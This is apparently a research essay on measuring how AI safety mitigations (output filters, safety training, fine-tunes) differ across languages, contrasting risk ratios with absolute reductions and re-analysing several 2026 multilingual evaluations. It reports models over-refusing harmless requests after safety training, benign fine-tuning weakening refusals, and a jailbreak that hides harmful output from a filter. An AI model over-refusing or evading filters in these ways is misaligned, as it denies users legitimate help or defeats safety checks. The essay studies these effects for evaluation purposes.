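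These simulations do not cover rare outcomes. Ge and Díaz kept every true probability between 5% and 95% and limited the predictions to the same range. Group B and the English prompts in Llama-3.2-1B would fall outside that range.

Fuchs and Kreiss did test rare outcomes, with overall rates from 0.2% to 20%, and applied no such cut-offs. One of their DR-learners is the same as Ge and Díaz's. When positive outcomes were few, the DR-learners that divide by a predicted rate gave inaccurate estimates of the risk ratios and ranked people poorly by effect. Cutting off small predictions might help, though it would add some bias, so the two sets of results are compatible.

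Once tuned, the case-only learner was the most reliable method for estimating the spread of the risk ratios. On simulated data, it and the tuned T-learner usually estimated the spread accurately with about 800 or more positive outcomes, while an S-learner tuned in the standard way rarely did with fewer than 12,800. Among seven real randomized datasets, the case-only learner succeeded in every run on one and in 77% of runs on another, but no method was reliable on the other five. No method consistently ranked people best. Fuchs and Kreiss acknowledge that their simulated effects suit the case-only learner.

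They also found that accuracy depends much more on the number of positive outcomes than on their rate. With fewer than a few hundred positive outcomes, no method ranked people reliably. A low base rate is therefore a problem mainly because it leaves few harmful outputs to learn from, and an evaluator can compensate by running more prompts. Liang and colleagues' test of Llama-3.2-1B produced 1,147 harmful outputs across both runs, but only 88 of them were in Chinese and 6 in English.

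Neither benchmark includes EP-learning or the relative risk forest, so there is no direct evidence on whether the forest finds differences in risk ratios better than a well-tuned classifier trained on the harmful outputs.

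## When a mitigation's relative effect should be the same in every group

Even a precisely estimated difference in risk ratios between two groups may not mean that the mitigation works less well in one of them. It depends on how the mitigation changes individual outputs. An output filter can only turn harmful outputs into safe ones, so its risk ratio is the share of harmful outputs it fails to block, whatever the base rate. A fine-tune can also turn some safe outputs into harmful ones, and its risk ratios will then differ between groups with different base rates, even if it acts the same way in both.

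### Two ways to change an output

Let a be the share of harmful outputs that the mitigation makes safe, and b the share of safe outputs that it makes harmful. The harmful outputs that remain are the ones it failed to fix, p0(1 − a), plus the ones it created, (1 − p0)b:

p1 = p0(1 − a) + (1 − p0)b

Colnet and colleagues give an equivalent formula for medical treatments and call it the entanglement model, because it mixes the treatment's effect with the baseline risk. The two main effect measures follow from it:

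RR = (1 − a) + b × (1 − p0) / p0

ARR = a × p0 − b × (1 − p0)

If b is zero, the risk ratio is 1 − a at any base rate, though the ARR still depends on the base rate. If b is above zero, the risk ratio also depends on the number of safe outputs per harmful one, which is 49 at a base rate of 2% and 1 at a base rate of 50%. The table shows a mitigation with a = 0.6 and b = 0.02 in every group.

| Base rate | Rate with the mitigation | Risk ratio | ARR (points) | Odds ratio | Safe-response ratio |
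|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.8% | 1.38 | −0.8 | 1.39 | 0.99 |
| 4% | 3.5% | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.01 |
| 10% | 5.8% | 0.58 | 4.2 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 21.0% | 0.42 | 29.0 | 0.27 | 1.58 |

An evaluator would conclude that the mitigation raises harmful output by 38% in the group with the lowest base rate and cuts it by more than half in the group with the highest. Both conclusions are correct, even though a and b are the same in every group. The mitigation increases harmful output wherever the base rate is below b / (a + b), which is 3.2% here. None of the four effect measures is constant across the groups.

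Even a small b can matter where harmful output is rare. A b of 0.5% adds 0.12 to the risk ratio at a base rate of 4%, but less than 0.01 at a base rate of 40%.

### Output filters and recall

An output filter is a classifier that reads a model's response and blocks it if it seems harmful. Blocking a safe response may annoy the user, but it doesn't produce a harmful output, so b is zero. The share of harmful responses that the filter catches, a, is what machine-learning researchers call the classifier's recall. Therefore:

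RR = 1 − recall, and RRR = recall

The hypothetical filter that halved harmful output in groups A and B has a recall of 50% in both. For any filter of this kind, the risk ratio differs between groups exactly when recall does.

Some designs don't follow this rule exactly. If an application asks the model to try again after a flag, a harmful answer could replace a safe one that the filter blocked by mistake, which would put b above zero. If a filter stops a response partway through, the user may already have read the harmful part, so a could be lower than the recall.

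Recall also ignores false alarms. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026) describe a filter that scores each token of a response as the model generates it. They retrained it to reduce false alarms. On WildGuardTest, one of the six English benchmarks they used, the share of safe responses that it flagged fell from 14.1% to 4.9%, while the share of harmful responses that it missed rose from 28.7% to 30.1%. The filter became much more usable, but its risk ratio got slightly worse, from 0.29 to 0.30.

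### Recall by language

*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain et al., 2025) introduces a family of safety classifiers trained on 17 languages and reports several classifiers' recall on collections of toxic text. The table converts each recall figure into the risk ratio the classifier would achieve as a filter if it caught the same share of a model's harmful responses.

| Classifier | English | Portuguese | Ukrainian | Thai |
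|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (Qwen2.5 version) | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Google's moderation service | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| DuoGuard | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The Qwen2.5 version of PolyGuard missed 54% of the Thai texts and 15% of the English ones. The ARR could easily hide this weakness. In the unedited Llama-3.2-1B, the base rates were 22.0% in Thai and 1.9% in English. With the recall in the table, PolyGuard would lower them to 11.8% and 0.3%, an ARR of 10.2 points in Thai and 1.6 in English. Measured in percentage points, the filter would look about six times as effective in Thai as in English, even though it misses more than half of the harm in Thai.

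These risk ratios only roughly show how much the language itself matters, because each language has its own dataset and the texts are not model responses (the Thai ones, for example, are tweets). PolyGuard's recall was lower in Thai than in Ukrainian, even though its training data included Thai and not Ukrainian, so the difficulty of the texts may account for much of the gap. Even within English, Lenin and colleagues' filter missed 6.4% of harmful responses on one benchmark and 30.1% on another, a larger ratio than that between PolyGuard's miss rates in Thai and English.

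Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *BabelSafe* how far recall depends on the type of harm. They wrote test cases in 13 language settings, based on AI regulations and policy documents, and pooled the results. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, the judge model from Liang and colleagues' study, caught 44% of the simplest unsafe queries, but only 4% of unsafe queries disguised as professional or bureaucratic enquiries and 3% of unsafe responses, which were borderline by design. PolyGuard caught 67%, 21% and 24% of the same three sets. Part of the drop probably reflects disagreement about what counts as unsafe, since neither classifier received the rules behind the labels. Still, the same filter could produce very different risk ratios in two groups of users if one group's harmful outputs are subtler, even when it understands both groups' languages equally well.

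A test that uses translations of the same responses in every language avoids this problem. Kumar and colleagues built one, PolyGuardPrompts, but researchers usually report its results as F1 scores, which combine recall with precision (the share of flagged responses that are harmful). *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lists F1 scores for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B on these responses that range only from 76.6 in Japanese to 78.9 in English when the classifier treats controversial responses as safe. The average is 77.6 whether it treats them as safe or unsafe, although the unsafe setting flags more responses and so can't have a lower recall. An F1 of 77.6 is compatible with any recall from 63% to 100%, or any risk ratio from 0.37 down to 0. Nearly equal F1 scores therefore don't show that a filter has nearly equal risk ratios across languages.

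F1 and recall can move in opposite directions. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on conversations in English and ten African languages, with safety rules in the same language as the conversation.

| Classifier | F1, English | F1, African languages |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.7 | 41.8 |

CultureGuard, another multilingual classifier, has a much lower F1 in the African languages, but Abdullahi and colleagues found that both CultureGuard and PolyGuard had their highest rates of missed violations in English. As a filter, CultureGuard would therefore have a better risk ratio in the African languages than in English, and its lower F1 there must come from false alarms. Abdullahi and colleagues also give error rates by language, from 24% in Swahili to 44% in Nyanja, but these combine misses with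 false alarms, so we can't convert them into risk ratios either.

Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) found in *AfriGuard* that, on users' prompts in ten African languages, Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful prompts, while other specialised classifiers more often flagged safe ones. *SingGuard* (2026) similarly finds that several classifiers flag too few unsafe prompts in languages other than English, which keeps their precision high but lowers their recall. Developers who want to compare a filter across languages should publish its recall for each language.

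### When a fine-tune creates harmful outputs

A fine-tune changes the model itself, so it can make some responses worse, for example by changing the model's language ability. Azime and colleagues found that models often fail to help with unsafe requests in African languages because their answers are garbled or incomplete, not because they detect the danger. If a fine-tune made such a model more fluent, some of its useless answers could become harmful, which would raise b. A fine-tune that made the model less fluent could raise a without teaching it anything about safety.

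If a and b are the same in two groups and b is above zero, the group with the higher base rate has the lower risk ratio, because b × (1 − p0) / p0 shrinks as p0 rises. If b is zero, the two risk ratios are equal. So if the group with the higher base rate has the *higher* risk ratio, a or b must differ between the groups, unless the result is due to chance or measurement error.

Liang and colleagues' weight edit to Llama-3.2-1B had a higher risk ratio in Bengali than in Chinese (0.80 against 0.44), and Bengali also had the higher base rate (57% against 19%). If the edit had fixed the same share of harmful responses and made the same share of safe ones harmful in both languages, it would have left at most 79 harmful responses in Bengali. It left 144, so it must have fixed a smaller share of harmful responses in Bengali, made a larger share of safe ones harmful, or both.

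Indonesian had a higher base rate (33%) and a lower risk ratio (0.37) than Chinese, so the edit may have worked the same way in both languages. With a = 0.71 and b = 0.036, the formula gives the published counts of 27 harmful responses in Chinese and 38 in Indonesian. These may not be the true values of a and b, since the gap between the two risk ratios is also small enough to be chance. But the match shows that someone who took the gap as evidence of a better edit in Indonesian could be wrong even with unlimited data.

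The same values cannot apply to every language. With b = 0.036, the edit would have made about 11 safe English responses harmful, but English had no harmful responses after the edit. In Hebrew, the number of harmful responses rose by six, so at least six must have gone from safe to harmful, though that could be noise. Hebrew and Indonesian also started with almost equal base rates and ended at 37% and 12%, a difference visible on every scale.

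### The medical dispute over which measure is stable

Doctors need a stable effect measure when they apply a trial's result to a patient whose risk differs from the participants'. Suppose a drug lowered the risk of an event from 20% to 10% in a trial, and a new patient has a 60% risk without it. The patient's risk with the drug would be 30% if the risk ratio is stable, 40% if the odds ratio is stable and 50% if the risk difference is stable. Huitfeldt and colleagues argue that researchers should put stability before every other consideration when they choose a measure.

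The empirical case for the risk ratio comes from comparisons across many trials. Andersen cites Schmid and colleagues (1998), Furukawa and colleagues (2002) and Deeks (2002) as evidence that relative effects generally vary less with baseline risk than absolute effects do. Shirvaikar and colleagues cite the same three papers to justify a forest that splits on risk ratios. Part of this pattern may be arithmetic, because a low baseline risk limits how large the absolute reduction can be but doesn't limit the relative reduction.

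Huitfeldt and colleagues explain this causally, using models in which each patient either has or lacks a "switch", a combination of characteristics that determines whether the treatment works in that patient. In their example, penicillin given for a throat infection can prevent rheumatic fever but can also cause anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Suppose 80% of patients in every group have bacteria that are susceptible to the drug, and it prevents rheumatic fever in those patients. The risk ratio is then 0.2 in every group, however common rheumatic fever is without treatment. If the drug causes anaphylaxis in the 1% of patients in every group who are allergic, the stable measure is the survival ratio, which is 0.99.

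These results depend on strong assumptions, which Huitfeldt and colleagues acknowledge:

- The treatment never has the opposite effect. Penicillin, for example, must never cause rheumatic fever. In the a-and-b model, this means that either a or b is zero.
- The switch is unrelated to baseline risk.
- The switch is equally common in the groups being compared.

An output filter meets the first condition by design, so the argument for the risk ratio is stronger for filters than for most drugs. The second condition can still fail, for example if a jailbreak that asks for answers in code both produces more harmful output and hides it from the filter. Groups that used this jailbreak more would have higher base rates and higher risk ratios. When the third condition fails, the risk ratio reveals a difference that matters. *Mindel C. Sheps (2022)*, a paper on the statistician's work, explains that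 anything that predicts how common the switch is will change the effect on the matching scale. For a filter, language is such a predictor if the classifier recognises harm better in English than in Thai.

The *switch relative risk* turns Sheps's rule into a single measure. It equals RR − 1 if the treatment lowers risk, zero if it has no effect, and 1 minus the survival ratio if it raises risk. Huitfeldt and colleagues credit the measure to a 2007 paper by van der Laan and colleagues. If a mitigation only fixes harmful outputs, the switch relative risk is −a, and if it only creates them, it is b. If a mitigation does both, the measure still varies with the base rate. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.02, it is +0.008 at a base rate of 2% and −0.58 at 50%.

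Not everyone accepts that the risk ratio is usually stable. Shirvaikar and colleagues cite Poole and colleagues (2015) and Doi and colleagues (2022) for settings in which the risk difference or the odds ratio is probably more stable. Huitfeldt and colleagues say the theoretical support for a generally stable risk ratio is unclear, so they specify the conditions under which it would be stable.

Colnet and colleagues make a mathematical case for the risk difference. They prove that, among measures whose overall value is a weighted average of the subgroup values, only the risk difference (or a rescaled version of it) can separate the treatment's effect from baseline risk both within subgroups and in the whole population. Suppose a mitigation has a risk ratio of 0.5 in group A and 0.9 in group B, and the groups are equally large. If the base rates are 40% in A and 4% in B, the overall risk ratio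 is 0.54. Swapping the base rates raises it to 0.86, although neither group's risk ratio has changed. If the ARR were instead fixed at 2 points in A and 1 point in B, the overall ARR would be 1.5 points in both cases.

This is a good reason not to assume that a filter's overall risk ratio will carry over to a product with a different mix of users. It is a weaker reason to compare groups in percentage points, because the theorem applies when the ARR in each group can stay the same while the base rate changes, and a filter's ARR is its recall multiplied by the base rate. Colnet and colleagues also show that within a subgroup, the risk ratio equals 1 − a for any treatment that can only help.

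They illustrate the exception to their theorem with Russian roulette, which kills one player in six. Among people who already have a 10% risk of dying during the study, playing raises the risk to 25%. Among people with a 70% risk, it raises the risk to 75%. The risk difference falls from 15 points to 5 because the game can't add deaths among people who would have died anyway. The survival ratio is five-sixths in both groups, which matches the game's one-in-six chance of death.

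Andersen reanalysed two trials and found that a different scale was more stable in each. Risk ratios varied less than risk differences across levels of baseline risk in SPRINT, which compared intensive with standard blood-pressure control. The reverse was true in PARAMEDIC2, which tested adrenaline for cardiac arrests outside hospital.

But the PARAMEDIC2 result may not be evidence against Sheps's rule. Andersen's outcome was survival to hospital admission, which adrenaline makes more likely, so under the rule the relative effect should be calculated from deaths before admission. Suppose adrenaline prevents 15% of those deaths at every level of risk. Survival would rise from 5% to 19% in a high-risk group and from 20% to 32% in a lower-risk group. The risk ratios for survival would be 3.9 and 1.6, and the absolute gains 14 and 12 points. This would produce the pattern that Andersen found,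 even though the relative reduction in deaths was the same in both groups. The published comparison doesn't test this explanation.

### Estimating a and b by running each prompt twice

Medical researchers have to argue about a and b because a trial never shows the same patient's outcome both with and without treatment. Colnet and colleagues note that a and b are not identifiable when both are above zero, meaning different pairs of values fit the trial's results equally well.

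Published totals leave the same uncertainty about AI mitigations. For Liang and colleagues' edit, the Chinese counts are compatible with any a from 56% to 100% and any b from 0% to 11%. In Bengali, a could be anywhere from 20% to 94%, and b could have any value. English is the only one of the eight languages where the totals determine both, because no harmful responses remained. The edit fixed all six harmful responses and created none. But six responses are too few to estimate precisely how often the edit would fix harmful responses to other English prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for a is 54% to 100%. The interval for b is much narrower, 0% to 1.2%, because it is based on 307 safe responses.

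An evaluator who runs the same prompts with and without the mitigation can count the changes directly. Suppose 1,000 prompts give these results:

| | Safe with the mitigation | Harmful with the mitigation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful without it | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Safe without it | 882 | 18 | 900 |

Here a is 60 / 100, or 60%, and b is 18 / 900, or 2%. The total falls from 100 harmful outputs to 58, just as it would if the mitigation had fixed 42% of harmful outputs and created none. A developer would want to know which case occurred, because someone can read the 18 prompts that led to new failures and try to fix those failures. An evaluator who already has these counts for McNemar's test can estimate a and b for every language without extra data.

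Random sampling complicates this method. Suppose a mitigation does nothing, and every prompt has a 10% chance of a harmful output each time the model runs. From the first run to the second, 90% of the harmful outputs will become safe and 10% of the safe ones will become harmful, so the evaluator would estimate a = 0.90 and b = 0.10. The risk ratio would still be 1, because it depends only on the total number of harmful outputs in each run. Errors by the judge model also create false changes of this kind.

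With an output filter, the evaluator can avoid this problem by applying the filter to stored responses, so that the model never generates a second answer. For a fine-tune, there are three partial solutions:

- Run the original model twice and measure how often its labels change without any mitigation.
- Make the model always choose the most likely next token, which removes most of the randomness but may not match how the product runs.
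- Run each prompt many times in both conditions and look for prompts whose own rate of harmful output rose.

Repeated runs cost the most, but they can show whether a fine-tune made particular prompts more dangerous while lowering the overall rate.

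## What published evaluations show across languages

Three multilingual studies from 2026 report harmful-output rates with and without an intervention, so we can recalculate their results on both the absolute and relative scales. A fourth reports only differences. Switching scales overturns some of the conclusions about languages, but not all. The choice of scale matters least when the languages had similar base rates.

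### Safety alignment in six languages

Yoon, Park and Ritter (*Who Pays More for Safety?*, 2026) asked whether safety alignment, the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, affects all languages equally. They compared four large open models with an unaligned version of each. The unaligned version is the control, so its rate of unsafe responses is the base rate. The harmful prompts came from MultiJail, which has 315 prompts in each language, and GPT-4.1 judged the responses.

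Safety Gain measures protection as the unaligned model's unsafe rate minus the aligned model's, which is the ARR. Safety Cost is how often, on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, a judge model prefers the unaligned model's answer. The paper concludes that most non-English languages face a "double penalty" of weaker protection and higher Safety Cost.

The paper's appendix gives the unsafe rate for every model and language, which is enough to calculate the RRR as well. Each cell shows the ARR in percentage points, followed by the RRR.

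| Language | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.5 / 74.0% | 59.4 / 89.9% | 78.4 / 93.6% | 72.1 / 91.5% |
| Chinese | 21.6 / 63.0% | 60.0 / 93.1% | 77.5 / 90.7% | 72.4 / 95.4% |
| Vietnamese | 18.7 / 53.6% | 58.1 / 86.3% | 76.8 / 90.3% | 69.5 / 89.8% |
| Arabic | 18.4 / 54.7% | 60.0 / 95.0% | 76.2 / 90.2% | 70.2 / 90.9% |
| Korean | 16.8 / 57.0% | 61.3 / 91.0% | 76.5 / 93.1% | 65.1 / 86.5% |
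| Thai | 25.1 / 73.8% | 56.8 / 94.7% | 79.0 / 95.8% | 70.5 / 91.4% |

Protection is weaker than in English in 14 of the 20 non-English cells, whichever scale we use. Thai is the only language whose comparison with English reverses between scales. In Llama-3.3-70B, alignment removed 79 unsafe responses in Thai and 71 in English, but there were more to remove in Thai (107 against 96), so the RRRs are almost identical. In Qwen2.5-72B, Thai has the smallest ARR of the six languages and the second-largest RRR.

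The scales agree this often because the base rates are so similar across languages. Within each model, the highest is at most 1.2 times the lowest. By contrast, in the small, already safety-trained Llama model that Liang and colleagues edited, the base rate was 30 times as high in Bengali as in English.

The double penalty is less common than Yoon and colleagues suggest. Of the 20 cells, nine have a smaller ARR and a higher Safety Cost than English, and eight have a smaller RRR and a higher Safety Cost. Using the paper's second set of costs for Qwen3-32B would add one to each count.

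Changing the scale cannot reverse the finding about cost, which compares a single number between two languages. If the number is higher in Thai than in English, the difference is above zero and the ratio is above one. In Gemma-3-27B, the average cost was 17.5% in English and 38.6% in Thai, which is 21 points higher or 2.2 times as high. The extra cost seems specific to prompts that sound dangerous. Averaged over the five other languages, it was 19.3 points in Gemma and 10.9 in Qwen2.5 on those prompts, but 6.2 points in Gemma and about zero in Qwen2.5 on ordinary ones.

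The evidence that protection differs between languages is weaker. If we treat all the responses as independent, none of the 20 ARRs differs significantly from the English one. Two of the 20 risk ratios do, those for Vietnamese and Arabic in Llama-3.3-70B (z of 2.2 and 2.1). We would expect about one by chance alone.

The evidence of weaker protection is most convincing for Vietnamese, where it appears in all four models. Out of 1,260 responses in each language, the aligned models gave 131 unsafe ones in Vietnamese and 84 in English, while the unaligned models gave 834 and 816. The ARR is therefore only 2.3 points smaller in Vietnamese, but the aligned models gave 56% more unsafe responses in Vietnamese than in English. The gap in protection has a z of about 1 in percentage points and about 3 on the log-ratio scale, though both values are too high because the four models answered the same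 prompts. On the difference scale, chance variation in the unaligned models' high rates obscures the clear gap between the aligned models' low rates.

Yoon and colleagues also write that languages such as Chinese achieve a Safety Gain nearly identical to that of English, and describe this as reaching the same standard of safety. The gains are nearly identical, with ARRs in Chinese and English within one point of each other in every model. But the aligned models' unsafe rate in Chinese ranged from half the English rate in Qwen3-32B to 1.6 times the English rate in Llama-3.3-70B. None of these differences is significant on its own, so the data show neither that the models are less safe in Chinese nor that they are equally safe.

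### Equal percentages and unequal points

In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested safety training itself. They turned harmful English prompts into templates, translated the templates and filled the gaps with new harmful or harmless terms. They trained small open models on the resulting data in 44 languages, first by supervised fine-tuning (copying good answers) and then by preference optimization (learning to favour a good answer over a bad one). The main test used 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, in many variants and 60 languages.

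| Model | ASR before | ASR after | ARR (points) | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% | 2.9% | 18.6 | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% | 2.0% | 13.9 | 87% |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% | 1.4% | 8.9 | 86% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% | 1.3% | 1.0 | 43% |

This training reduced harmful output by about 87% in each of the first three models, although the ARR was twice as large in Olmo as in Apertus-8B. The relative reduction was smaller in the fourth model, which ended at 1.3%, whereas an 87% reduction would have taken it to 0.3%.

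Another reading is that training brings every model to a similar final rate, wherever it starts. All four ended between 1.3% and 2.9% here. On a second test, built from WildGuard prompts, they started between 2.7% and 15.1% and all ended between 0.5% and 0.8%. If the final rate is a constant c, then:

ARR = p0 − c and RRR = 1 − c / p0

When a mitigation brings every group to the same rate of harmful output, the relative and absolute reductions both increase with the base rate, so both scales show the largest benefit for the groups that started with the most harmful output. Apertus-8B comes close to this pattern across languages. Before training, the attack success rate ranged from 4.8% in French to 31.8% in Amharic. Afterwards, it was between 0.4% and 2.1% in 57 of the 59 non-English languages, including Amharic at 1.3%.

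The choice between relative and absolute reduction also affects how training stages compare. On the WildGuard test, supervised fine-tuning lowered Apertus-8B's ASR from 10.5% to 2.3%, and preference optimization lowered it from 2.3% to 0.5%. Each stage removed 78% of the remaining harmful responses. In percentage points, the first stage's reduction was more than four times as large as the second's (8.2 against 1.8) because it started from a higher ASR.

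### Whether training closed the gap with English

Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that safety training narrows the multilingual gap in the models where that gap was largest. The next table shows ASR on the English HarmBench prompts alongside the average ASR across all 60 languages.

| Model | English | All languages | Gap in points | Ratio to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 5.5% → 0.9% | 10.3% → 1.4% | 4.8 → 0.5 | 1.9 → 1.6 |
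| Olmo-3-7B | 1.3% → 0.3% | 21.5% → 2.9% | 20.2 → 2.6 | 17 → 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.9% → 0.2% | 15.9% → 2.0% | 6.0 → 1.8 | 1.6 → 10 |

The gap shrank in all three models when measured in percentage points. When measured as a ratio, it shrank in two and grew about sixfold in Llama-3.1-8B. Training removed 98% of that model's harmful responses in English and 87% on average across languages. Someone using the model in a typical language is now much less likely to get a harmful response than before training, but about ten times as likely as someone using English to get one from the same kind of request.

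The tenfold ratio is imprecise because so few English responses were still harmful. The 95% confidence interval for the English rate runs from 0 to 0.5%. Even if the English rate were 0.5%, the average language's rate would be four times as high, compared with 1.6 times before training, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the ratio rose.

On the WildGuard test, Llama's gap between English and average ASR grew in both absolute and relative terms. Its ASR was 10.7% in English and 10.5% on average before training, and 0.2% and 0.8% after. Olmo's gap shrank from 12.9 points to 0.7, but its ratio rose slightly, from 6.9 to 8.

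### Languages outside the training data

Sixteen of the HarmBench languages did not appear in the training data, so they test whether the training carries over to new languages. In Apertus-8B, average ASR fell from 10.2% to 1.1% in the languages used in training and from 11.0% to 2.3% in the others. The ARRs are close (9.1 and 8.7 points), but the ASR after training was 11% of its original value in the training languages and 21% in the others.

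Neuwinger and colleagues describe the final rates as nearly the same and put the remaining gap at no more than 1.2 points. That is accurate, but the unseen languages still had twice the rate of harmful responses. Elsewhere, they express language gaps as multiples, reporting, for example, that translated WildGuard prompts got past four models' safeguards 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English originals. Partly because the unit changed, a reader could easily conclude that the gap was large before training and trivial afterward.

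The per-language results show where the unseen languages' disadvantage in Apertus-8B comes from.

| Language | In training data | ASR before | ASR after | ARR (points) | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Yes | 4.8% | 1.1% | 3.7 | 77% |
| Vietnamese | Yes | 5.3% | 0.5% | 4.8 | 91% |
| Hausa | No | 11.1% | 6.9% | 4.2 | 38% |
| Zulu | No | 12.4% | 9.7% | 2.7 | 22% |

Hausa's ARR falls between those of French and Vietnamese, which doesn't suggest a problem. But the RRRs for Hausa and Zulu are far below those for every other language, the next lowest being 70% for Nepali. Without Hausa and Zulu, the unseen languages have an average RRR of 87%, close to the 89% for the languages in training. The training therefore transferred well to 14 of the 16 unseen languages and poorly to two. The average ARR does not show this failure, and the average RRR makes it look like a mild weakness in all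 16.

The other two models behaved differently. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two groups of languages started at the same rate, 16.0%, and ended at 2.0% and 2.1%, so their reductions were nearly equal on every scale. In Olmo-3-7B, the unseen languages had both a smaller ARR (11.8 points against 21.5) and a smaller RRR (78% against 88%) than the languages in the training data. Olmo also got worse on every scale in Amharic, one of its training languages, where ASR rose from 5.8% to 23.1%.

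### A fourfold increase from a low base

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, measured this with 1,000 ordinary examples unrelated to safety. They translated the examples into eight languages and fine-tuned six small models on each version. They tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests, in English and in the fine-tuning language, and counted how often the models complied. Fine-tuning, the "treatment" in this study, usually raised the rate of harmful output.

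The most striking result is from Gemma-3-4B, which complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese after fine-tuning on Portuguese. The paper shows the underlying rates only in a chart. A fourfold rise could be from 2% to 8% or from 20% to 80%, but it requires a base rate of 25% or less. In the smaller Gemma-3-1B, the English base rate was 30.2%, so even total compliance would have been only a 3.3-fold increase. The Portuguese rate in that model rose 3.4-fold but reached only 60%.

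Hawkins and colleagues do give exact rates for three models in English, Portuguese and Hindi. The results for Gemma-3-1B contain both kinds of masking.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested in | Before | After | Increase (points) | Risk ratio | Safe-response ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | English | 30.2% | 72.0% | 41.8 | 2.4 | 0.40 |
| Portuguese | Portuguese | 17.7% | 60.3% | 42.6 | 3.4 | 0.48 |
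| Hindi | English | 30.2% | 76.8% | 46.6 | 2.5 | 0.33 |
| Hindi | Hindi | 16.6% | 42.0% | 25.4 | 2.5 | 0.70 |

After fine-tuning on Portuguese, the increase in percentage points was almost the same for English and Portuguese prompts, but the risk ratio was 2.4 for English and 3.4 for Portuguese. After fine-tuning on Hindi, the risk ratios were the same for English and Hindi prompts, but the increase in percentage points was nearly twice as large for English.

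Mindel Sheps's rule, to use the safe-response ratio when an intervention raises risk, provides a third way to compare the languages. After the Portuguese fine-tune, the model's rate of safe responses was 40% of its old level in English and 48% in Portuguese. By this measure the fine-tune did more damage in English, the reverse of the ranking by risk ratio. The Hindi fine-tune also did more damage in English, where the rate fell to a third of its old level, compared with 70% in Hindi.

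The paper's main claim about languages is that fine-tuning in a language other than English amplifies the safety impact. The evidence is that, in two-thirds of cases, compliance rose by a larger multiple when the researchers fine-tuned and tested a model in another language than when they did both in English. They note that the other languages usually had lower base rates, but do not repeat the comparison in percentage points. For Gemma-3-1B, compliance rose from 30.2% to 65.5% in English, a 2.2-fold increase. In Hindi it rose 2.5-fold, which counts as amplification even though the increase was ten percentage points smaller.

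The Portuguese results for the same model support the claim on either scale, with compliance rising by 42.6 points, compared with 35.3 in English. So do the Portuguese and Hindi results at a gentler fine-tuning setting, where compliance rose by 24.8 points in Portuguese and 26.7 in Hindi, compared with 13.9 in English. Amplification is therefore probably real in this model, but the two-thirds figure may overstate how common it is.

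Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the base rates may be low because the models were worse at these languages before fine-tuning. If so, some of the rise in compliance could come from better Hindi or Portuguese rather than weaker refusals.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Safety training can also raise the rate of over-refusal, often from close to zero. In Neuwinger and colleagues' study, Olmo-3-7B's average over-refusal rate across languages rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. Its English rate went from 10.3% to 10.1%, so an English-only test would have missed this side effect in both absolute and relative terms.

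For individual languages, the risk ratios become close to useless. Over-refusal rose from 0.2% to 19.3% in Latvian, nearly a hundredfold, and from 8.8% to 36.1% in Belarusian, about fourfold. Belarusian had the larger increase in percentage points (27 against 19) and the larger relative fall in answered requests (30% against 19%), even though its risk ratio was much smaller. The Latvian ratio is so large mainly because the untrained model almost never refused in that language. It is also very sensitive to rounding, since a published 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, which would put the ratio anywhere from 77 to 129.

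The risk ratio is undefined when the base rate is zero. Yoon and colleagues tested Gemma-3-27B on prompts from OR-Bench-Hard, which are harmless but chosen to provoke mistaken refusals. The unaligned version refused none of the 100 prompts in any language, while the aligned version refused 22 in English and 53 in Vietnamese. In Vietnamese, alignment removed 53% of answers and raised the refusal rate by 53 percentage points. The two figures are equal because the unaligned version answered every prompt, so an evaluator can report either.

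### Differences without base rates

*SEDATE* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety method that needs no training. It monitors a set of neurons that respond to aggressive text in all seven languages studied. If their signal crosses a threshold while the model is writing, the method dampens those neurons and pushes the model's internal state towards the pattern it shows on harmless text. If the signal stays high, the user gets a fixed refusal.

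One evaluation used Llama Guard 3 to label responses from seven models but published only the change in the unsafe rate. In Mistral-7B before instruction tuning, for example, the rate fell by 56.1 points in English and 36.9 in Japanese. The RRR can't be smaller than the ARR, so the method removed at least 56% of unsafe English responses and 37% of unsafe Japanese ones. These figures don't show which language had the higher RRR. If the base rates were 75% in English and 40% in Japanese, the RRRs would be 75% and 92%. If both base rates were 75%, the RRR would still be 75% in English but only 49% in Japanese.

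The results for the instruction-tuned Llama model are even harder to interpret. Its unsafe rate fell by 1.05 points in English and 14.6 in Japanese. Either the method hardly worked in English, or the model gave very few unsafe English responses to begin with. The second explanation seems likely for a model trained to refuse. Basu and colleagues similarly attribute Qwen-instruct's small improvements to its already being comparatively safe.

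The missing ratios would be especially useful for this method because, like an output filter, it intervenes only when it detects harm. The RRR would help show whether it detects harm as well in Japanese as in English. It may not, since the neurons distinguished aggressive from harmless text most clearly in English. The study's main safety score can't be used to calculate a risk ratio because it is the average of a model's harmfulness grades on a continuous scale, rather than a rate.

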